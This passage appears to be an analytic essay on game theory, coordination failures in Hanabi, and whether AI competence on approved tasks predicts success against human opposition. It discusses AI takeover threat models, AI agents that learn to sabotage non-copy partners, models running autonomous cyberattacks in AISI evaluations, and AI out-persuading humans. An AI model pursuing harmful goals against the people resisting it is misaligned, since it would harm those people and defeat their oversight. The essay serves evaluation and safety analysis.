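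A random opponent is much weaker than a malicious one. Suppose the agent sets one Boolean variable, the opponent then sets another, and the agent wins if the formula is true, which happens exactly when the two values differ. A malicious opponent can copy the agent's value and always win, but if the opponent chooses by a fair coin flip, the agent wins half the time.

A planner does almost the same calculation against a malicious opponent as against a random one. It works backwards through the tree of possible moves, taking the best result on the agent's turns. On the opponent's turns, it takes the worst result if the opponent is malicious and the average if the opponent is random. With 40 moves and two options for each, the tree has about a trillion endings in both cases. Papadimitriou's result implies that neither problem has a general polynomial-time algorithm unless P equals PSPACE.

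*Random Debaters and the Hardness of Approximating Stochastic Functions* (Condon, Feigenbaum and colleagues, 1997) shows that several games against nature, in which the opponent plays at random, are PSPACE-hard even to approximate. This means that computing a good enough estimate is at least as hard as solving any problem in PSPACE. Sampling is often an easy way to estimate how well a given policy does on average against a random opponent, but there may be far too many policies to try.

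One example is a traveler who has to cross a network while its links fail at random, with probabilities that depend on where the traveler is. Another is a solitaire version of Mah-Jongg, in which the player removes matching pairs of tiles from a stacked layout and the hidden tiles are in random order. If layouts can be any size, even a rough estimate of the best possible chance of winning is hard to compute. In the formula game, telling a certain win from an almost certain loss can be just as hard.

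This is consistent with MDPs being in P, even though an agent playing against a coin is in a fixed environment, because the MDP result assumes a table that lists every state. A formula can describe a trillion outcomes in a few lines, and such a short description of a large world can make planning hard without any opponent.

Papadimitriou's result therefore counts against a simple ranking of environments by hostility, but it doesn't show that hostility never matters to computation. Replacing one of the players in a simple stochastic game with coin tosses leaves an MDP, which is in P. Feigenbaum also described it as an open question whether random players can replace strategic ones in games with private information without changing their complexity class. Problems in the same class can also take very different amounts of time. Drucker (2020), in *An Improved Exponential-Time Approximation Algorithm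 for Fully-Alternating Games Against Nature*, offers a better way to estimate the value of games against random players, but it still takes exponential time.

### Agreeing on an equilibrium

The results for teams assume that one planner chooses everyone's policy. Partners who plan separately have another problem that opponents in a zero-sum game do not have.

The equilibria of a zero-sum game are interchangeable, so opponents don't need to agree on which one to play. Suppose the game has value v and two equilibria, (x, y) and (x′, y′), and the agent plays x while the opponent plays y′. The agent gets at least v, because x guarantees it, and at most v, because no policy can get more against y′. The agent therefore gets exactly v. Neither player can gain by switching alone, since the other's guarantee still holds, so (x, y′) is an equilibrium too. Liu and colleagues note that all the equilibria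 of a zero-sum Markov game also have the same value.

Partners sometimes do. Suppose Ann phones Bob and the line drops. If exactly one of them calls back, they get through and each earns 1. If both call, they get a busy signal, and if both wait, nothing happens. One convention is that the original caller rings back, and another is that the receiver does. Each of them earns:

| | Bob expects the caller to ring back | Bob expects the receiver to ring back |
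|---|---|---|
| Ann expects the caller to ring back | 1 | 0 |
| Ann expects the receiver to ring back | 0 | 1 |

Both conventions are equilibria, and each is optimal when both players follow it. But if Ann follows one and Bob the other, they earn nothing. Practicing with partners who shared their own conventions would not have revealed a mistake in either policy.

Ann's payoffs are those of matching pennies, with 0 instead of −1 for a mismatch, so she can guarantee herself 1/2 by tossing a coin. If Bob wanted the call to fail, she could guarantee no more than that. But Bob is trying to help, so 1/2 is only half of what they could have earned together.

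If the line keeps dropping, they can learn from their failures, but then each faces a nonstationary environment. Ann's knowledge of Bob's habit is out of date once he changes it, just as it would be if he were an opponent. If both switch conventions after every failure, they keep missing each other, like the commuters who all changed roads at once. If each switches with probability 1/2, then half the time exactly one of them switches and they match, so on average they need two more dropped calls to match. Once they match, neither has a reason to change.

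### Hanabi with strangers

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. They have to play the cards in the right order and can give each other only a limited number of hints. Researchers compare an agent's self-play score with its cross-play score, which it earns when paired with a different agent.

*Adversarial Diversity in Hanabi* (Cui, Lupu and colleagues, 2023) explains how self-play can produce agents that do well only with copies of themselves. Suppose 30 per cent of the partner's cards are playable, and an untrained agent happens to take action X 60 per cent of the time when the card is playable and 40 per cent of the time when it isn't. By Bayes' rule, the card is playable with probability 0.39 after X and 0.22 after any other action. The partner therefore has slightly more reason to play the card after X, and the reward for a successful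 play strengthens both agents' habits. Eventually X means "play this card", even if the action itself reveals nothing about the card.

In another training run, action Y may acquire this meaning by the same accident. Agents from the two runs can both be excellent with their own copies and still misread each other. Cui and colleagues cite several earlier studies which found that such arbitrary conventions make self-play agents difficult to work with.

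Hanabi is a Dec-POMDP, a class of problems that is intractable in the worst case, yet agents can learn to play it well with copies of themselves. The NEXP result therefore explains little about what makes Hanabi difficult in practice, where unfamiliar conventions seem to be the more serious obstacle.

An earlier method called off-belief learning avoids many arbitrary conventions. When the partner decides whether to play its card after X, the training program redraws the hidden card as if a random player had chosen X. The card is then playable with probability 0.3 whichever action came before, so training doesn't reward using X as a signal. A hint that names the card's number still helps, because the information is true whoever gives it. Separate runs reliably arrive at similar conventions. But the method requires a simulator of the game, and it works only when players take turns and everyone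 can see every action.

Poor cross-play can come from sabotage as well as from a clash of conventions. To get a varied set of test partners, researchers have trained agents to score well with their own copies and badly with other agents. Cui and colleagues found that such agents learned to sabotage games with other agents rather than play in a different but sensible way. The agents detected when their partner wasn't a copy and then ruined the game, for instance by playing unplayable cards.

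Cui and colleagues' method chooses the new agent's training partner again at every step. With a fixed probability, the partner is an existing agent, and the reward counts against the new agent. Otherwise, the partner is a copy of the new agent, and the reward counts in its favor. The new agent can't tell which partner comes next, so it can't save its bad moves for the existing agent. Combined with off-belief learning, the method produced several strong Hanabi agents with distinct styles of play.

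### Accidental and deliberate failure

The claim that hostile environments are harder holds up best when the agent has weaknesses that an opponent can exploit. A partner with different conventions can cause as many failures as an opponent, but it isn't looking for the agent's weak points. If a weakness is rare, a partner who knows about it may be able to steer the game away from it, while an opponent who knows about it can use it every time. The claim doesn't hold as a general rule for computation or coordination, where problems with a shared goal can be harder.

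Ordinary testing also reveals one kind of failure more easily than the other. If half of strangers follow a different convention, a trial with ten will almost certainly include at least one mismatch, whereas even 1,000 random thieves might not expose the owner's fixed code.

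## What this implies about AI systems trained on cooperative tasks

People usually judge AI systems by how well they do tasks that somebody wants done, such as writing code or answering questions. Many accounts of AI catastrophe, however, involve a system that pursues a harmful goal against people who are trying to stop it. Here is a cautious argument about how much the usual tests tell us about such a conflict:

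1. Most training and testing of AI systems happens where nobody opposes the system.
2. A good average on such tasks puts no limit on how badly the system could do against an opponent who adapts.
3. People resisting a harmful goal would adapt.

So competence at approved tasks does not by itself show that a system could defeat opposition.

This argument is a reconstruction, and its second step comes from the mathematics of exploitability. Writers on AI risk have defended something close to the third step. Barak and Edelman (2022), in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, argue that people in such a conflict would use every tool they had, including AI. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, a list of possible gaps in the case for existential risk, imagines that much better advertisements would soon meet much better "immune responses", and that brilliant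 AI prosecutors would face equally brilliant AI defense attorneys.

The conclusion is about what the evidence shows, and it leaves open that the AI would win. Success at approved tasks can still count for something. Suppose we think there is a 20 per cent chance that a system could overcome determined opposition. Suppose also that a system with this ability would pass a hard programming test 90 per cent of the time, and a system without it 60 per cent of the time. If the system passes, the chance becomes

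0.2 × 0.9 / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6) = 0.27

These invented inputs show that the conclusion depends on how much more often the dangerous system would pass than the other one. If both would pass 90 per cent of the time, we learn nothing about opposition from the result.

### Training against opponents

One objection to the first premise is that developers do train AI systems against opponents, as they did with AlphaStar and many poker programs. Competition can also teach skills that are useful elsewhere. OpenAI's *Competitive Self Play* describes simulated robots that learned to tackle, duck and dive for a ball by playing simple contests against one another. A robot that had learned sumo wrestling stayed upright in a simulated wind it had never encountered and couldn't sense, while robots that had only learned to walk fell over immediately.

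OpenAI's robots became too closely tuned to their opponents and failed against new ones, so OpenAI began training each robot against a varied pool. Adam Gleave and colleagues later tested how robust robots from the same OpenAI team were. Gleave said in a 2020 interview with Daniel Filan that the robots had trained for 500 million to 2 billion time steps. His team froze the robots' policies and trained attackers against them for at most 20 million steps, which took less than a day on a desktop computer.

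In a penalty shootout, the attacking goalkeeper learned to fall over and wriggle on the ground without trying to block the ball. The kicker then failed to kick properly and sometimes fell over too. A goalkeeper that moved at random looked much the same to a human observer but didn't have this effect. When Gleave's team hid the goalkeeper's position from the kicker, the attack mostly stopped working, although the kicker then did terribly against an ordinary goalkeeper. So self-play had taught the robots to play soccer without making them hard to exploit.

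Security exercises don't necessarily involve an opponent either. In a capture-the-flag exercise, a model has to find and exploit weaknesses in a computer system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Somebody designed the obstacles, but if nobody changes them while the model is working, the environment is fixed. The word "most" in the first premise is hard to check for AI training as a whole, but it is much easier to check whether a cited test had an opponent.

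### How large is the gap?

In April 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, which describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that AISI estimates would take people 20 hours. Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

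A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The newer Mythos Preview also completed a second simulated attack, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

These networks had no active defenders or defensive tools. The models started with access to the network and were not penalized for actions that would set off an alert. In April, AISI said it therefore couldn't be sure whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system. AISI still described its simulated networks as undefended in July.

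These scores set an upper bound on the same policy's worst-case performance, because a defender can always do nothing. The most damaging defender will therefore hold the attacker to its undefended score or less, although a clumsy defender might help the attacker by accident. The scores don't set a lower bound, and neither does the proof that a policy with a good average can have a terrible worst case. That proof also doesn't show that the gap is large for any real system, so a critic of the second premise can fairly ask for a measurement.

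*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) reports an experiment in which AI agents attacked simulated networks with and without other AI agents defending them. The attackers succeeded between 41 and 100 per cent of the time without defenders, and between 0 and 55 per cent of the time with them. In a military scenario with 15 computers, a defender running on Claude Opus 4.6 kept the attacker out of all of them. In a business scenario, it tripled the time the attacker needed and reduced the number of computers taken over by 45 per cent.

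Opposition made a large difference, at least here, but the effect varied a lot between scenarios. In the business scenario, the defender only limited the damage. The ranges for defended and undefended networks also overlap, so knowing that a network has a defender isn't enough to predict the result. These figures compare having a defender with having none, and don't measure how much either side would gain from studying the other between attacks.

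*AgentCyberRange* (2026) also reports mixed results. The AI systems it tested completed a fair number of realistic attack tasks and got past some automated defenses. But their performance varied a lot from run to run, they struggled with long sequences of steps, and they left warning signs under pressure from defenses.

Another objection to the second premise is that general skill may include the ability to adapt during a contest. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI increasingly sees cyberattack skills as a by-product of general improvements in autonomy and programming. An ability to respond to opponents could arise the same way.

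A system with frozen weights can still limit how much an opponent exploits it. For example, a rock-paper-scissors program that runs Hedge never changes its code, but even an opponent who knows that code can expect to finish at most 148 points ahead over 10,000 games. The same opponent would finish 10,000 points ahead against a program that always plays Rock.

A system that learns well enough from its opponent's moves can be hard to exploit even if it has never met that opponent, but it has to learn quickly. Gleave told Filan that his group was trying to build policies that an opponent might fool once but not repeatedly. He called this challenging because reinforcement learning usually needs so much experience that a robot could lose many games of soccer before it improved. Language models can use earlier parts of a conversation without retraining, but researchers have to measure how well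 they do this against a determined opponent.

### Who is the fixed target?

The third premise assumes that people would adapt to the AI. But laws, office routines and old software change slowly, while an AI system can try a new approach within minutes. In that case, the AI might be the attacker, and human institutions the fixed policy it studies.

Some evidence supports this objection. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of the cyber tasks that leading models could complete 80 per cent of the time had been doubling every 4.7 months. If this continued for a year, the length would grow almost sixfold, so an organization that reviewed its defenses once a year would face a very different attacker each time. AISI warns that the trend is not a prediction, and the tasks are self-contained exercises. In a separate exercise, AISI used AI agents to look for weaknesses in a test copy of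 its own systems. One basic commercial alerting system didn't flag any of the agents' activity. This is only one product, but it shows that a defense can be in place and fail to respond.

How much slowness matters depends on the speed of both sides. Suppose an attacker finds a new weakness every ten days on average, at random times, and the defender takes 30 days to fix each one. On average, three weaknesses are open at once, and at least one is open 95 per cent of the time. If the defender takes two days instead, at least one is open only 18 per cent of the time. The defender adapts in both cases, so the third premise needs to include how quickly people would adapt.

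Barak and Edelman would answer that people can speed up by using AI themselves. They argue that the relevant contest is between an AI system with long-term goals and people assisted by AI systems with short-term goals. A short-term goal is to produce something that others can judge on its own merits, such as a program or a bridge design. A long-term goal needs a strategy that may take years to show results. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* partly supports their answer. A smaller model that can run on an organization's own machines matched the larger defender in the military scenario, and in the business scenario it detected the attacker in about 20 minutes instead of two hours.

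Barak and Edelman also doubt that greater intelligence helps much with long-term strategy. They argue that the world is so unpredictable that, beyond some point, a brilliant forecaster does no better than a simple rule, as with the weather. They cite Swedish data in which the chief executives of large companies scored 0.85 standard deviations above average on a test of cognitive ability, while doctors scored 1.2 above. Grace similarly notes that elephants don't rule over gnats, and that people with an IQ of 130 earn only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ. These comparisons between people are weak evidence about AI, because a future system might differ from all people much more than they differ from one another. Grace anticipates this objection and replies that human ability varies widely in some fields, such as chess.

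The argument about training seems stronger. A chess program can return to the same position and try another move, but a system acting in the real world can't. If each step of a plan has a 5 per cent chance of leading to a dead end, a 20-step plan reaches its goal 36 per cent of the time, but a 200-step plan does so only about once in 28,500 attempts. With the longer plan, a system rewarded only at the end would have almost nothing to learn from. Rewards for intermediate progress can help, but designing them requires knowing what counts as progress against an opponent.

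Barak and Edelman also expect systems to acquire most of their basic abilities before release, which would make the AI the side that stays fixed. But developers often replace their models. The version of Mythos Preview that AISI described in May differed from the one it described in April, so people who had studied the earlier version might have had to start again.

Several replies to these writers bear on the third premise. A reader of Barak and Edelman's essay commented that an AI needs to find only one strategy that gives it a large advantage, while Barak and Edelman have to rule out all of them. The same asymmetry made poker programs easier to attack than to build. Grace acknowledges that AI agents may have substantial advantages over people with AI tools in fast-changing strategic situations, which would include many conflicts.

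One of Grace's readers argued that an AI only slightly better than people at business could out-compete most of them. Small advantages do add up, since someone with a 52 per cent chance of winning each contest has about a 90 per cent chance of winning most of 1,001 contests. But this calculation assumes that the losing side never changes its approach, which contradicts the third premise.

In *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, Jenner and Treutlein (2022) argue more broadly that existing work already answers Grace's objections or that the objections disappear under a slightly different version of the case for risk. They also think current methods of giving AI systems the right goals are probably not good enough to prevent a catastrophe. Someone could accept all this and still accept the cautious argument above, because there can be good reasons to fear a system besides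 its scores on approved tasks.

### Persuasion without a rebuttal

Barak and Edelman were also skeptical about manipulation, arguing that superior intelligence is of limited help in getting a bone from a dog or a toy from a child. Recent evidence counts against this. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with either an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. The table shows how far human persuaders moved participants' opinions, compared with a chat about a neutral topic, and how much further AI moved them.

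| Human persuaders | Effect of the human persuaders (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The 56 debaters included four world champions. They had chosen the issues themselves, spent an average of eight paid hours preparing, and could win cash prizes. In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, talking to an AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, while talking to a professional canvasser raised it by about 7 pence.

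These results are impressive, but each persuader talked to a different participant, so the debaters never had a chance to answer the AI's claims. Participants could disagree, and many started out opposed, but they weren't trying to defeat the AI.

Hackenburg and colleagues gave 43 of the debaters a chance to adapt by inviting them back for two four-hour coaching sessions. They could talk to the AI, read its instructions, see how much each of their earlier conversations had changed the participant's mind, and see what the AI would have said in their place. Afterwards, they made 54 per cent more factual claims per conversation, but their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point, which could easily be chance. The AI's lead over them, measured separately in each experiment, fell from 6.0 points to 4.1.

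Eight hours of coaching didn't close the gap, even with excellent access to the AI. But the debaters were learning to persuade more like the AI rather than to counter it.

The AI's advantage seems to have depended on its speed and the length of its replies. It normally replied in less than a second with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. In a further condition, Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly human speed and length, and it only tied with the coached debaters. It also made fewer factual claims per conversation, about 12 instead of 37. An opponent who could slow the AI down, or an audience that insisted on short answers, might therefore remove much of its lead.

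It is harder to predict what would happen if a debater could reply to the AI directly. Hackenburg and colleagues found that participants were largely unable to tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones, and that both were about equally persuasive. A debater could point out the false claims, which might reduce the AI's influence. But a debater who needs a minute and a half to correct one claim may face about six new ones in the next message. AI tools could help the debater keep up, but the researchers disabled pasting to keep AI-written text out of the human persuaders' messages. This allowed a clean comparison between people and AI, but it left out people using AI, the combination that Barak and Edelman consider most relevant.

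The effects also faded with time. When Hackenburg and colleagues questioned participants from the first three experiments again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4. The AI still had a small lead, but a campaign would have to keep talking to people to keep them persuaded.

### What a better test would vary

A more informative test would give the same system the same task several times and change only the opposition. Three features of the opponent matter most:

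| Feature | Weakest version | Intermediate version | Strongest version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptation | No opponent | Responds during the contest | Also changes its methods between contests |
| Access | Knows only past results | Has full records of past contests | Can practice against a copy of the system |
| Time to prepare | An hour | A week | Several months |

Tests should vary the opponent's access to the system and its preparation time separately. If an opponent with a copy of the system and three months to prepare does well, we can't tell whether the access or the time made the difference. The AI's ability to adapt should vary too, because if only the opponent can learn, the test's design makes the AI a fixed target. One version might start afresh in every contest, another might keep records of earlier contests, and a third might receive more training between contests.

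To test persuasion, researchers could have a debater and an AI address the same participant and answer each other. Some debaters would know nothing about the AI, some would have read its earlier conversations, and some would have AI tools of their own. The researchers would ask for the participant's opinion immediately and again some months later. To test network attacks, they could compare results on the same network with and without defenders. In April, AISI announced plans for simulated networks with active monitoring and real-time responses to incidents.

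Such tests need more runs than most have had. Mythos Preview improved from 3 successes in 10 attempts to 6 in 10, but if the two versions were equally good, a difference at least that big in either direction would still appear in about a quarter of such comparisons. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a drop from 60 per cent to 30, a test needs about 40 runs in each condition, which is expensive when a single run can last for hours.

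Evaluators should report how a system's success rate changes as its opponent gets stronger. Two systems might both succeed in 60 per cent of unopposed runs, yet one might still succeed in 55 per cent against an opponent with a month's practice, while the other falls to 5 per cent against one with an hour's. If the opponent fails, they should also report how hard the opponent tried.

The speed of the human response needs measuring too. Researchers can't rehearse a whole society's response to a hostile AI, but they can measure how long a particular organization takes to notice an intrusion, agree on a response and carry it out. They could then compare that delay with the time an AI system needs to find another way in.
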